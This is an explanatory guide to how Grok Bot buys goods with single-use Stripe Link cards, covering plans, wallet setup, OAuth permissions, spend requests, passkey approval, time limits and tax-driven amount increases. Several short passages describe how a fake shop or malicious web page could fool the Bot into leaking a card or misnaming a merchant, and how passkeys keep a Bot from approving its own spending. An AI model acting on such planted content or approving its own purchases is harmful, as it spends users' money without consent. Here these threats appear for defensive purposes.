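# Grok Bot purchases with single-use cards from Stripe Link: setup, approval, payment, limits and refunds

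## What Grok Bot's purchase feature is and who takes part

Grok Bot is an AI agent from SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It carries out tasks on a computer in the cloud. Since 28 August 2026, users in the United States have been able to buy things through it. The user names an item, Grok Bot finds it at an online merchant, the user approves the amount, and Grok Bot places the order.

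Grok Bot pays through Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe that stores a person's cards, bank accounts and addresses. Once the user approves a purchase, Link issues a single-use virtual card number, which Grok Bot enters at the merchant's checkout. The money comes from the user's own card or bank account, but neither Grok Bot nor the merchant receives that card or account number. Stripe's developer guide, *Link Agent Wallet*, gives the example task "Buy me this book from Stripe Press", which is Stripe's own publishing house.

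### Launch dates

Stripe had the payment side ready before Grok Bot was on the market. On 29 April 2026, Stripe (2026) announced 288 products and features, including wallets for AI agents, at Sessions, its annual conference in San Francisco. The trade publication Payments Dive reported that the news came in that day's opening keynote. Stripe first called the product "Link's wallet for agents" and now calls it Link Agent Wallet in its documentation. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the product manager Dan Hill offered it to anyone building a shopping agent or a personal assistant, and said Link had more than 200 million customers.

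SpaceXAI released Grok Bot, which began as an internal prototype, as a beta on 11 August. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) gives examples of office work: drafting sales follow-ups, processing invoices, and reproducing a software bug and filing the ticket. The purchase feature launched on 28 August, for US users first, with mobile support to follow.

Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot Desktop Stable* (2026), a third-party changelog, fits that date. It lists the release of version 0.30.0 of the desktop app at 2:49 a.m. UTC on 29 August, when it was still the evening of the 28th in the continental United States. The new items include virtual cards, with outcomes such as approved, denied and "needs auth". Another entry, "Stripe link for Grok Bot identity/billing linking", may refer to the Link wallet or only to how users pay for their subscriptions.

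Musk said on 4 October that the company, SpaceXAI, would be renamed SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Current documentation uses the names inconsistently, and the older name xAI still appears in places.

### Grok Bot and the plans that include it

Users message Grok Bot much as they would message a colleague. They can set up several agents, which SpaceXAI calls Bots, and give each one a job. All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its browser, files and signed-in accounts. They keep working after the user closes their laptop. Because Bots can operate websites through the browser, they can use sites that have no special interface for software, including most online shops.

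According to SpaceXAI's *Get started*, the Bot shows an "approval card" and waits when an action needs permission. This card is a prompt in the chat, not a payment card. If the Bot can't complete a step, such as signing in with a passkey (a credential that a person unlocks on their own device by face, fingerprint or device code), the user can take control of the cloud computer, do the step by hand and give control back.

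Access was narrow and expensive at first. The August beta was open only to subscribers of SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. (Cursor is an AI coding tool, and Grok Bot uses Cursor accounts for sign-in.) By 21 August, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded, SpaceXAI's documentation also listed SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the Standard seats of Cursor Teams. In September 9to5Mac reported that the cheapest way in had fallen from $300 a month to $20, the price of Cursor Pro. Parvez (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, was still writing of a "jumble of subscription plans" on 8 November, and the description is fair. Cursor's *Plans and billing* gives the present position:

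| Subscription | Does it include Grok Bot? |
|---|---|
| The X Subscription: Premium, Super or Ultra, for individuals or team seats | Yes |
| The X Subscription: Free or Plus | No |
| Legacy Cursor plans: Pro, Pro+, Ultra and self-serve Teams | Yes |
| Individual SuperGrok, SuperGrok Plus, SuperGrok Heavy or X Premium+ | Yes, after the user links that account |
| Self-serve Grok Business seat | Yes, after the user signs in with the Grok account that holds the seat |
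| SuperGrok Lite | No |
| Cursor Enterprise or Grok Enterprise | By arrangement with an account manager |

There is also a free trial, which provides a usage credit valid for seven days. Cursor lists no separate tier or fee for purchases. The subscription covers the agent's working time, in most cases as a weekly allowance, and the user pays for goods separately through Link. Searching shops and filling in forms count as agent work, so a long product search presumably uses some of the allowance even if it doesn't lead to an order.

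It is less clear whether purchases work on phones. In September, 9to5Mac reported iPad and Android versions of the app, in addition to the original iPhone version. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Mobile*, last updated on 11 November, describes in detail what works on a phone, including timers and garage doors, but doesn't mention buying through Link. Phones connect to the same Bots and the same cloud computer as the desktop app, and users can approve a Bot's actions from a phone, so a purchase that begins on the desktop might well continue with only a phone at hand. That is an inference from the design, and SpaceXAI warns that some desktop controls are missing on mobile.

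### The five parties to a purchase

Suppose the book from Stripe Press costs $30 with postage. Five parties have a part in getting it to the reader.

The user connects Link to Grok Bot beforehand, asks for the book, and approves the $30. Only the user is responsible for judging whether it is the right book at a sensible price.

Grok Bot finds the book and sends Link a spend request, which Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* defines as a request to spend a specific amount at a specific seller. Each request covers one intended purchase, so three books from three shops would take three requests. If the user agrees, Grok Bot gets the single-use card number and completes the checkout with it, without ever holding the user's money.

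Link stores the user's cards and bank accounts, shows the user the purchase request, and issues the card after the user approves. It creates these cards with Issuing, a Stripe service that other businesses can use to build their own cards and wallets. Link also logs every transaction, so the user has a record outside Grok Bot of what the agent spends.

The fourth party is the issuer of the funding method, which is the bank or card company behind the saved card or bank account the user has chosen to pay with. The $30 comes from that funding method. The issuer can refuse a charge in the usual way, for instance when the account is short of money. Grok Bot has no contact with the issuer, and Link handles the transfer of money between the funding method and the single-use card.

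The merchant receives an order, a delivery address and a card number. The merchant needs no agreement with SpaceXAI and doesn't have to be a Stripe customer, because the number works like any other card number. According to Stripe's guide, the card can be used "anywhere on the internet", which must at least mean anywhere that takes cards. The merchant can be in another country, although the feature restricts where the buyer can be.

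Most public information about the roles of Link and the merchant comes from Stripe, which writes for developers of any agent that uses Link. SpaceXAI is the source for Grok Bot's cloud computer, plans and approval prompts. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists Grok Bot among the agents that work with the wallet. In a later announcement about Muse, Meta's personal agent, Stripe wrote that the wallet "helps power payments for Grok Bot", which leaves open the possibility that Grok Bot also pays in other ways. SpaceXAI says little about the connection, and its *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated on 23 November, discusses purchases and saved cards without mentioning Link.

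Stripe's general documentation describes features that Grok Bot may not use. For example, Link offers agent payments to customers in the United States and Canada, but SpaceXAI launched its feature only for US users. Link also advertises an option to approve a budget and let the agent spend within it, which Grok Bot may not have. Meta and Stripe chose to have Muse users approve the total directly in the chat, but that choice may not apply to Grok Bot. Stripe's documents are therefore good evidence for how a Link card behaves with any agent, but weaker evidence for what a Grok Bot user sees on the screen.

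### How a card payment works, and where the single-use card fits

In an ordinary online purchase, the buyer enters a card number, expiry date and security code in the merchant's checkout form. The merchant's payment processor, the firm that handles its card payments, sends these details and the amount over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that enough money or credit is available and that nothing looks like fraud, then approves or declines the payment within seconds.

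When the issuer approves a charge, it authorizes the payment and reserves the money. After a $30 authorization, a buyer who had $200 available has $170, but the merchant has not yet been paid. The merchant collects the authorized amount in a later step called capture. Some merchants capture the payment immediately, while others wait until they ship, which may be days later. If the merchant never captures it, the reservation eventually lapses and the $30 becomes available again.

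The three card details used to buy the book still work afterwards, at other shops and for other amounts. Subscriptions and saved cards depend on this, and so does the trade in stolen card numbers.

A single-use card doesn't change the merchant's side of the process. Grok Bot fills in the payment form, the processor sends its request over the network, and the merchant gets an authorization and later captures the money. Anchorage, a crypto and banking firm with its own payment service for agents, describes the checkout step in the same terms. Link created the card number for this purchase, so the authorization request goes to the issuer of Link's card instead of the user's bank. One purchase therefore involves two payments. If the purchase is $30, the merchant collects $30 from the single-use card, and Link collects $30 from the funding method, which is the user's own card or account.

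Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes single-use cards as virtual cards for one task or session that become invalid automatically after use. A shop that kept the number on file, or a thief who later copied it from the shop's records, couldn't use it for another purchase. The merchant can still capture a payment the issuer has already authorized, since this completes the original purchase. Stripe can also restrict the card to a particular amount, currency and merchant.

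### Why an agent needs a card of its own

Online checkout pages are designed for people paying by card. Several companies are developing standards that would let software pay shops more directly, but as Hill conceded at the launch, these protocols are "still gaining adoption". Until then, agents have to use the payment methods that sellers already accept, which for a Bot with a browser means the card form. Without a card number, it can fill a basket but can't complete the purchase unless the user steps in to pay.

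A user can give Grok Bot their real card by saving it in Vault, SpaceXAI's store for logins and payment details. Saved passwords stay hidden from the AI model when a Bot uses them to sign in to websites. But SpaceXAI explains that in chats in the Grok Bot app, the Bot can read a saved card's number and security code, and can type them at checkout without a separate approval for each payment.

That is convenient, but it gives a reusable card number to a system that reads web pages and email written by strangers. The Bot might type the number into a fraudulent shop, or leave a copy in a file on the computer that all the user's Bots share. Whoever finds it could keep spending until the owner notices and cancels the card, and the owner then has to update every service that bills it. If a single-use number leaks after the purchase, the owner has nothing to cancel. SpaceXAI advises users who want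 to approve every payment to keep their card out of Vault.

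## Choosing and connecting a way for Grok Bot to pay

Besides using Link, users can give Grok Bot a real card, in a photo or through Vault, or have it order from a shop that already keeps their card on file. The crypto payments company MoonPay also offers a tool called PayBox, but documents it only for the Grok chatbot, which is a different product.

| Way to pay | Card details the agent can see | Who approves each payment |
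|---|---|---|
| Connected Link wallet | A single-use number with its security code and billing address | The user, in Link |
| Photo of a real card | Whatever the photo shows | Undocumented |
| Real card saved in Vault | The full number and security code, in app chats | Nobody separately |
| Card saved in a shop account | What the shop displays, usually the last four digits | Nobody, unless Grok Bot's own checks stop the order |
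| PayBox, in the Grok chatbot | None | The user, unless they have allowed the AI to act within limits |

Link takes longer to set up than the other payment methods, but it exposes less afterwards. However, SpaceXAI has not published which permissions Grok Bot requests from Link, or whether the single-use card number passes through the AI model before reaching the checkout form. Stripe recommends that companies running agents on their own servers write the card details to a file to keep them out of the model's transcripts, but developers don't have to do this.

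### Giving the Bot a real card

In a post on 10 October 2026, Elon Musk described a quicker method, giving Grok Bot a photo of a card. Musk has also promised to repay losses. SpaceXAI has not explained how the photo method relates to Link. The Bot might type the card number directly into a shop's checkout, or the photo might only add the card to a Link wallet as a funding method. The merchant would get a single-use number only in the second case.

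SpaceXAI's security guidance, updated more than six weeks after Musk's post, doesn't mention card photos, and it generally advises keeping payment details out of the chat. A photo sent in chat may also be hard to delete. According to xAI's *Troubleshooting*, part of SpaceXAI's documentation, Grok Bot stores conversations separately from the cloud computer, so deleting files from that computer doesn't delete the chat. The image may also leave the company, because Grok Bot picks an AI model for each task, and xAI's *Frequently asked questions* says the model can come from an outside provider.

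Vault is better documented, but the documents conflict. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* says that a Bot fills in saved cards without seeing the values, while SpaceXAI's guidance says that the Bot can read them in app chats. A user should assume that SpaceXAI is right, because its guidance is specifically about cards and explains that the Bot needs the details to type them at checkout.

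The rules have also loosened since the launch. In August, xAI wanted the Bot to hand control of the computer to the user for payment confirmations. By November, the list of things a user must do by hand included only one payment step, a bank's verification of the card.

A user who wants to pay with a real card without storing it can enter the details in a Secure Form when the Bot asks for them, but must leave the box for saving the card to Vault unchecked. Grok Bot puts the details into the web page without showing them to the model.

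### Using a card that a shop already has

Many shops store card details in customers' accounts. A Bot with access to one of these accounts can spend with the saved card without entering new card details, and it sees little of the card's information. The purchase doesn't go through Link, so there is no spend request or single-use card number.

A sign-in can also give more access than the user intended. According to Cursor's *Grok Bot How Tos*, all of a user's Bots share signed-in accounts until the sign-in expires. If someone signs in so that one Bot can track a parcel, the others could also use that account to place orders.

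Auto Review automatically checks the Bot's actions, including placing an order, and either lets them run or asks the user first. Most actions run without a question. xAI says sensitive actions "can" stop for approval, but it doesn't promise that every purchase will. Users can add a rule that makes the Bot ask before purchasing, a sensible precaution for anyone who leaves a Bot signed in to a shop. The rule has no effect if the user switches Auto Review off.

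### PayBox belongs to the Grok chatbot

MoonPay launched PayBox in Grok on 31 August, three days after Grok Bot's purchase feature. PayBox stores cards and crypto wallets, and lets an AI agent prepare a transaction for the user to approve with a passkey. The Paypers reported that card payments run through Visa's system for purchases by AI agents, so PayBox never has access to the raw card number. For each stored card or wallet, the user can choose to approve every transaction or let the agent act alone within set limits.

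MoonPay's PayBox connects to Grok, which xAI confirms is a different app from Grok Bot. *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (MoonPay, 2026) directs users to add PayBox as a custom connector on the Grok website's connectors page and sign in. *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026) also describes a launch inside the chatbot. That launch was global, whereas Grok Bot's purchases are not available globally.

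Users may be able to add PayBox to Grok Bot anyway. Custom connectors in the chatbot use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI assistants to outside tools, and Composio's *How to Add MCP Servers to Grok Bot* describes how to connect a remote MCP server to a Bot. But MoonPay gives no instructions for this, and some features may not work as they do in the chatbot.

### Connecting a Link wallet

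For Grok Bot, Link tells users to download the app, ask for a purchase and choose Link as the payment option. The rest of the setup, as Link describes it for all agents, has four steps:

1. The user signs in to Link or creates an account.
2. They provide identification and payment details. The card or bank account they add here can become the funding method for purchases.
3. They set up a passkey.
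4. They authorize the connection between the agent and their Link account.

The user needs a passkey because Link doesn't accept a password as approval for an agent's purchase. When the user creates a passkey, their device generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives Link the public one. To approve a purchase, the user unlocks the private key with their face or fingerprint, and Link checks the resulting signature with the public key.

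The user should do this step on their own phone or laptop. Passkeys saved there don't work on the Bot's cloud computer, according to xAI's advice on signing in to websites. This is inconvenient for other sign-ins, but here it prevents the Bot from approving its own spend requests.

Cursor's marketplace includes *Stripe Link*, a plugin Stripe made for obtaining single-use payment credentials, and Grok Bot uses the Cursor plugin library. Cursor doesn't specify whether Grok Bot's built-in purchases use this plugin or a separate connection. If Link appears among the connected apps, "Added" means only that the user has installed it, and "Needs auth" means they still have to sign in. Connected apps are available to every Bot on the account, so connecting Link for one Bot would probably let all of them send spend requests.

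### What the authorization allows

The last step uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service use part of a person's account at another service without receiving the password. Stripe's *Authorize your agent with Link Agent Wallet* describes the sequence for agents that run on a company's servers, as Grok Bot does.

The agent's software sends the user's browser to Link's sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants. If the user signs in and agrees, Link sends the browser back with a single-use code that expires after ten minutes. The company's server exchanges this code, together with a secret that identifies the company, for an access token. The token represents the user's permission, and the server includes it whenever the agent asks Link for something. In Stripe's example the token lasts an hour, but the server can renew it without asking the user again.

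The payment permission, `payment_methods.agentic`, lets an agent create spend requests and collect the resulting card or other credential. It doesn't let the agent spend money without approval, or see the user's real card or bank account number, bank balances or past transactions.

Another permission covers the user's name and email address, and three more cover the list of connected financial accounts, their balances and their transaction history. Stripe's *Add financial insights to your agent* also separates purchases made through Link from transactions at outside banks and card companies. A shopping agent needs none of this financial data to place an order. The authorization screen is worth reading carefully because the user can grant some permissions and refuse others, and SpaceXAI has not published the list of permissions Grok Bot requests.

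An agent connected only for shopping can still look up the shipping addresses saved in Link, and it receives a billing address with each card. Stripe also lets it check the user's agent spending limits and how much of them the user has used that day and over 30 days. This helps the agent avoid requests that are bound to fail, but it also shows the agent roughly how much the user has recently spent through agents.

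The access token would be valuable to a thief, although it can't approve a purchase by itself. For connected apps in general, Cursor keeps OAuth tokens on its own servers and lets Bots use the apps without receiving the tokens. If the Link connection works the same way, a malicious web page couldn't trick a Bot into giving the token away.

### Who is eligible

The sources differ on which countries are covered. SpaceXAI's launch covered only the United States, and Stripe's developer documentation adds Canada. Link's help page also includes Mexico, Japan and Singapore, while Link's New Zealand site still describes the wallet as available in the US and "coming soon globally".

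SpaceXAI's narrower limit applies only to Grok Bot, but the lists from Stripe and Link differ even though they cover the same wallet. The longest list may be the most recent, though neither Stripe nor Link explains the difference.

Someone who lives in the United States and has a US Link account meets every version of the eligibility rule. Stripe and Link both say Canadians can use the wallet, but Grok Bot may not offer it to them. The evidence is weaker still for people in Mexico, Japan and Singapore, because it comes only from Link's help page.

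Link determines availability by the country where the user created the account, and changing the address later has no effect. Someone who opened an account in Germany and then moved to Chicago would get the message "Not available in your region". They would have to create a new Link account with a US phone number, address and eligible payment method.

### Why Link may refuse a card

A card that works when its owner shops with Link may not work when an agent makes the purchase. Link says eligibility can depend on the country of the account, the country that issued the card, the card's brand, the currency, and the agent or type of payment. It doesn't publish which combinations work. A user who thinks Link has made a mistake can send its support team the exact error message and the last four digits of the card.

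A card that passes these checks can still fail because the bank declines it or its details are out of date. Link may also require proof of identity first, and one of the checks that Stripe lists involves a Social Security number. In all these cases, the original spend request can no longer be used. The user has to choose another card, update the old one or complete the identity check, and then Grok Bot has to send a new request.

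The default card in Link is worth checking before the first purchase. Link charges it unless the agent names a particular card or account. If the default isn't eligible, Link charges the first eligible card or account, which may not be the one the user expected.

### Disconnecting Grok Bot

To end the connection, the user opens the Link app, goes to Connected Apps, selects the agent and taps Disconnect. Link allows several connected agents at once, so anyone who wants to stop all agent purchases has to disconnect each one.

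Revoking access in Link is more reliable than removing a plugin in Grok Bot. Stripe tells developers to cancel the permission with Link and delete their own copy of the tokens when a customer disconnects, but the user can't easily check that they have. SpaceXAI also advises users to revoke access at the original service after uninstalling a connector. Deleting the Bot leaves browser sessions on the cloud computer, so it isn't a substitute. Disconnecting Link doesn't remove the other ways to pay, so the user has to remove a card from Vault and sign out of shops separately.

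Once the user disconnects, Grok Bot can't request any more cards. All existing spend requests and virtual cards expire, so if Grok Bot is halfway through a checkout, its card will probably stop working. Link doesn't promise that disconnecting will cancel a payment the merchant has already authorized, and it directs users who see a charge after disconnecting to its support team.

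## How Grok Bot asks to spend and how the user approves

After the user connects Link, each purchase starts with a spend request. xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, updated on 12 November, says a Bot can pay with Link at checkout but doesn't describe the request, so the details here come from Stripe and Link. The guide also lists two other wallets, X Money and Shop Pay, which Link's approval rules don't cover.

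### What the request contains

The agent fills in the whole request. If the seller takes payment through an ordinary card form, Stripe requires an amount, a description of the purchase, and the merchant's name and web address. The other fields are optional.

| Field | What the agent enters | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The total in the currency's smallest unit, so 3500 means $35.00 | Yes |
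| Currency | A three-letter code, or nothing for US dollars | Probably, with the amount |
| Merchant name | The name of the shop | Yes |
| Merchant web address | The product page or the shop's site | Probably |
| Description | At least 100 characters on what the agent is buying and why | Yes |
| Line items (optional) | Each item's name, with quantity, unit price, picture or link if the agent adds them | Yes, if the agent includes them |
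| Totals (optional) | Separate lines for subtotal, tax, shipping, discounts, tips and so on | Yes, if the agent includes them |
| Funding method (optional) | One of the user's saved cards or accounts | Probably |

Stripe says explicitly that the approval screen shows the description, line items and totals. Vellum's *Agentic Payments*, a guide to another AI assistant that pays through Link, describes requests that include the merchant, amount and purpose. The entries marked "probably" are details that Stripe lets an agent correct so the customer sees the right information.

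Link adds a reference number, a status, the time and the address of an approval page. The merchant provides no information directly, so the user sees only the Bot's description of the checkout page, and that description may contain mistakes.

The merchant's name on the approval screen may be wrong. For a card purchase, Link relies on the name and address the agent typed, and Stripe describes no check that these match the shop where the Bot will enter the card. If a fake shop has fooled the Bot, the screen may well show the name of the real shop it imitates. On some checkouts, an agent can use another Stripe credential instead of a card number, and Link then works out who the seller is.

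The description must be at least 100 characters, so the agent has to write a sentence or two. Stripe wants it to name the item, the seller and the reason for the purchase, but the only check Link documents is for length, so a vague or wrong description could still pass.

According to Stripe's *Creating Payment Credentials*, a set of instructions for AI agents, the agent should know the final total, including shipping and tax, before it asks to spend. It should also know details such as size, color and delivery option. Otherwise the request may be too small to cover the purchase, or the user may not recognize what it is for.

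### A $131 request for running shoes

Stripe's documentation includes a sample request for trail running shoes from a made-up shop called Example Store. The shoes cost $120 and shipping costs $11. The agent enters these figures in cents:

- One pair of running shoes: 12000
- Subtotal: 12000
- Shipping: 1100
- Total: 13100

The amount of the spend request is therefore 13100 cents, or $131. An agent that entered 131 without converting dollars to cents would request $1.31. Stripe doesn't mention any check that the separate lines add up to the amount requested, so the user should check the total.

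The 135-character sample description includes the names of the shoes and the shop, and the reason for the purchase: the customer chose this pair after comparing three options with the shopping assistant. With this description, the line items and the totals, the user can recognize the purchase and see why a $120 pair costs $131.

The sample request doesn't mention size or color. Line items have no field for either, so the agent has to put them in the item's name or description. Stripe tells agents to find out these details, but its example would pass the required checks without them. A user shown this request couldn't tell whether the Bot had chosen a size 9 or a size 10.

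### From creation to an answer

By default, Link asks for approval as soon as the agent creates the request, and the status becomes "pending approval". An agent can also create the request first and ask for approval later, and until then the status is "created".

If the user approves, the status changes to "approved" and the agent can collect the card. If the user refuses, it changes to "denied". The agent is then supposed to ask the user what to do next, and it needs a new request to try again. If the user doesn't answer in time, the request expires and Link charges nothing. Link also uses "expired" when the user approved but the agent didn't use the card in time.

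The status "requires action" covers the card and account problems that force the agent to start again with a new request. It also covers 3D Secure, an identity check by the bank that issued the user's card. Once the user passes that check, the same request continues.

According to Link, approval immediately triggers an initial authorization for the requested amount on the user's funding method, and the agent receives its single-use card. For the running shoes, that would reserve $131 before the Bot had paid the shop, so a pending $131 charge in a banking app doesn't prove that the shop has an order.

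If the connection fails while an agent is creating a request, the agent may get no confirmation that Link received it. To prevent duplicates, Stripe lets the agent attach an idempotency key, which is a label for one intended purchase. If the agent sends the request again with the same key, Link returns its original response instead of creating a second request. The key is optional, and without it the user might get two requests for the same purchase.

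Link warns that repeated attempts can create duplicate or stuck requests, and that an active request may block new ones. A user who sees a second prompt for $131 should check Link's activity list and the shop's order history before approving it.

### Approval by passkey, Face ID or Touch ID

Users can reach the approval screen in several ways. According to Stripe's *Link CLI*, the manual for a command-line tool that agents can use to contact Link, the user gets a push notification. The agent also gets a link to the approval page, which Stripe tells it to show in full. Hill said at the launch that users can review requests on the web or in Link's iPhone and Android apps. Anyone who doubts a link in a chat can open the Link app and look for the request there.

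The user needs a passkey, Face ID or Touch ID to approve a spend request. Link says it does not accept passwords so that only a human can approve one.

That matters because a Grok Bot can use saved passwords and read one-time codes that arrive in a connected Gmail or Outlook account. If Link accepted a password and an emailed code, a Bot with access to both might be able to approve its own request. But it can't use a passkey stored on the user's phone.

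Hardware security keys, such as YubiKeys, are a possible exception. SpaceXAI lets the Bot's browser use a key plugged into the user's desktop computer, and this setting is on by default on Mac and Windows. Link doesn't specify whether such a key can approve a purchase. Even if it can, the user has to approve every use of the key, so an unexpected prompt to use it is a reason to stop and check what the Bot is doing.

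The biometric check shows only that someone who can unlock the device approved the request. If the passkey accepts the phone's code, that could be a relative who knows the code. Link also can't verify whether the person read the description.

### Whether the prompt appears in Grok Bot or in Link

Grok Bot's own approval cards are separate from Link's spend requests. They typically offer "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". Choosing "Always allow" saves a rule that lets similar actions run without further approval.

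It is not certain whether Grok Bot users approve a Link purchase through Link or within Grok Bot itself. According to Stripe's general instructions, users approve purchases on Link's website or in its app. But Stripe has also announced in-chat approval for Muse, which shows that an AI company can build the step into its own product.

Grok Bot may do the same. The card outcomes in the August changelog would fit a prompt in Grok Bot that shows an amount to allow or deny, but they would fit equally well if Grok Bot only displayed the answer the user gave in Link. xAI's guides to approvals and to the Bot's computer don't settle the question, though the computer guide refers readers to a separate payments page, "Pay for things".

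Most likely, Grok Bot shows the purchase in the chat and Link checks the passkey. This is an inference from Link's statement that every purchase needs biometric approval, which makes no exception for Grok Bot. However, Link also advertises an option to approve a whole budget, so users may not have to approve each purchase separately.

Pressing "Allow" in Grok Bot may not be enough to approve a purchase. If the Bot is still waiting afterwards, a spend request may be pending in Link. "Always allow" is a poor choice for purchases because it can remove a useful prompt in Grok Bot, and nothing in Link's or SpaceXAI's documentation suggests that it also approves future spend requests.

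### How long the user has to answer

Stripe gives customers 30 minutes to approve a purchase after the agent asks. Link's help page lists the same limit in its purchase instructions, but its answer about missed notifications lists 10 minutes as the time before a request expires.

Neither company explains the difference. The shorter figure might be out of date, or it might come from the agent's default waiting time, which is also 10 minutes. An agent can also set its own expiry time for a request, so the window may vary between purchases. Answering within 10 minutes is the safer choice.

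Another reason to approve quickly is that the agent may stop checking for approval before the approval window ends. In the process that Stripe documents, Link doesn't notify the agent when the user approves, so the agent has to keep checking the status (polling). The suggested setting in Stripe's tool is a check every two seconds, up to 300 times. That comes to 600 seconds, which is also the tool's default time limit and, as Stripe points out, is shorter than the approval window.

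Suppose the Bot asks for the $131 at 3:00 p.m. With the default settings, it stops checking for approval at 3:10. The user sees the notification late and approves at 3:12. If the approval window is 30 minutes, Link accepts the approval, reserves the money and makes the card available, but the Bot has stopped checking and doesn't buy the shoes.

If the user doesn't answer before the time runs out, Stripe's tool reports a polling timeout, so the agent shouldn't mistake the unanswered request for a finished one. The agent is then supposed to keep waiting or ask the user whether to continue.

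If the Bot doesn't respond after the user approves the request, the user can tell it that the request is approved and ask it to check the same request again. Asking it to start the purchase over could create a second request. The user should have time to do this, because the card in Stripe's sample response stays valid until 12 hours after the agent created the request. SpaceXAI may have chosen different settings for Grok Bot, and it hasn't published how long a Bot waits for Link.

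Grok Bot's own approval card stays open in a live chat until the user answers, so someone who returns after an hour may find the card still open when the spend request in Link has expired. A card from a routine, which is a task the Bot runs on a schedule or after an event, expires after 30 minutes.

If the user types a new message instead of pressing a button, Grok Bot closes any open card in that chat and doesn't carry out the action. This happens even if the message is "yes, buy them", so a user who wants to approve the purchase should press the button.

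### What the user agrees to

Link treats approval as consent to an amount rather than to a particular product. According to its help page, the user is responsible for everything the agent buys, even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one it first showed.

If the user approves $131 for size 10 shoes and the Bot orders size 9, or buys another model for $125, Link still treats the spending as approved. Users can easily miss this because the approval screen shows a description and perhaps a picture, so it looks like an order for a specific item. The description helps the user decide, but it doesn't restrict the Bot to that item.

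The approved amount is a maximum. The final charge may be lower if tax or shipping comes to less than the agent expected, but Stripe says a higher amount needs a new approval. Stripe also lets an agent correct the merchant's address or the line items on a request, but doesn't explicitly say that those changes need one.

The user therefore has to check the purchase before approving the money. The approval screen may not have all the necessary information, so it is worth opening the Bot's cloud computer from the preview beside the conversation and looking at the actual checkout page. These are the details to compare:

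- The merchant's name and web address should belong to the shop the user intended. The address in the Bot's browser is better evidence than the name in the request, because the Bot wrote the request itself. A misspelled domain or an unexpected redirect is a reason to deny it.
- The item should be the right model, size, color and version. If the request says only "running shoes", the user can deny it and ask the Bot for a fuller one.
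- The quantity matters even when the price looks plausible. Two cheap items can cost about as much as one good one, and a basket left over from an earlier visit may contain something extra.
- The total should match the checkout page, in the same currency, with shipping and tax included. An unexplained fee or tip is easier to remove now than after the order.
- The delivery address and method need a separate look. A spend request can show what shipping costs, but it has no field for where the parcel is going. A Bot that uses the default address saved in Link could send the shoes to the user's old apartment.
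- Recurring charges may not appear in the request at all, since it has no field that marks a purchase as a subscription. A $10 request could be for one month of a service that renews automatically, or for a trial that becomes more expensive later. The user has to find the renewal terms on the merchant's page. A single-use card shouldn't be able to pay the next bill, but that doesn't cancel the subscription.

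SpaceXAI recommends setting explicit limits for purchases when giving a Bot a task. For the shoes, the user could tell the Bot at the start to stop at checkout and show the size, color, delivery address and full price before it sends the spend request. Link's time limit doesn't start until the Bot asks for approval, so the user can check the basket without hurrying.

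## How the bot pays at checkout and what can stop it

When the user approves $131 for the running shoes, Link reserves that amount on the funding method and makes the single-use card available. The shop hasn't received anything yet. Grok Bot still has to get the card details from Link, enter them in the shop's payment form and submit the order.

### The card details and how long they work

Link leaves the card details out of its replies unless the agent asks for them. In Stripe's sample response, they are a Visa number, a security code, an expiry date and a billing address in San Francisco. The agent enters all of these in the form.

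The card in the sample has an expiry date of June 2029, which the agent types because card forms require one. The card actually stops working at the time given in a separate field, `valid_until`, according to Stripe's *create-payment-credential*. In the sample, that time is 3:40 a.m. UTC on 13 June 2026, exactly 12 hours after the agent created the spend request.

Twelve hours seems to be the normal period. The agent instructions on browse.sh, a third-party site, give the same figure and warn against using these cards for subscriptions. In Stripe's sample, the period starts when the agent creates the request, so the time the user takes to approve it counts toward the 12 hours. If the Bot asks for approval immediately and the user answers within the 30-minute limit, at least eleven and a half hours remain.

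That is enough time for an ordinary checkout, but the card can expire if the checkout is interrupted. Suppose the Bot creates a request at 10 p.m., the user approves it and goes to bed, and the shop then requires a step that only a person can complete. If the user completes it at 10:30 the next morning, the card will have expired and the Bot will need to create a new request.

### When tax raises the total to $140.60

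Some shops calculate tax or shipping only after the buyer has entered card details, so an agent can't always know the final price when it asks for approval. Suppose the user approves $131, and the shop then adds $9.60 in sales tax, 8% of the $120 price of the shoes. The total is now $140.60, which is more than the user approved.

Stripe lets the agent raise the amount on the existing request:

1. The Bot changes the amount to 14060 cents. This must be the new total, because an agent that entered only the difference would be asking for $9.60. The Bot can also add a line for tax, so that the approval screen explains the increase.
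2. The Bot asks for approval again.
3. The user approves $140.60 with their passkey.
4. Link raises the authorization on the funding method from $131 to $140.60, and the card now covers the full price.
5. The Bot submits the payment.

The increase works only if the user has already approved the original request and the Bot hasn't yet paid with the card. Even then, it can fail. Stripe doesn't list the reasons, but one obvious possibility is that the bank refuses to reserve more money.

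After a failed increase, the card still works for the original $131, which is enough only if the total comes down. If the shop offers free store pickup, for example, dropping the $11 shipping charge brings the total to $129.60 and the Bot can pay. Otherwise, Stripe recommends that the agent cancel the request and create a new one for $140.60, which the user must also approve.

The Bot should ask for the increase before it presses the pay button. If it tries to charge $140.60 when the user has approved $131, the request becomes unusable and the Bot has to create another for the correct amount.

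SpaceXAI hasn't documented whether Grok Bot updates its request or starts a new one when the price changes. Either way, the user should get a prompt for $140.60 soon after approving $131, and the new amount should replace the old one. If the Bot starts a new request, a banking app might show both reservations for a while, totaling $271.60 for one pair of shoes. Stripe doesn't specify how quickly the first reservation disappears.

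### Pending and final charges

Once the Bot completes the purchase, Link authorizes the final cost on the funding method. This cost can be lower than the approved amount. If shipping turned out to be $6 instead of $11, the user would pay $135.60 after approving $140.60.

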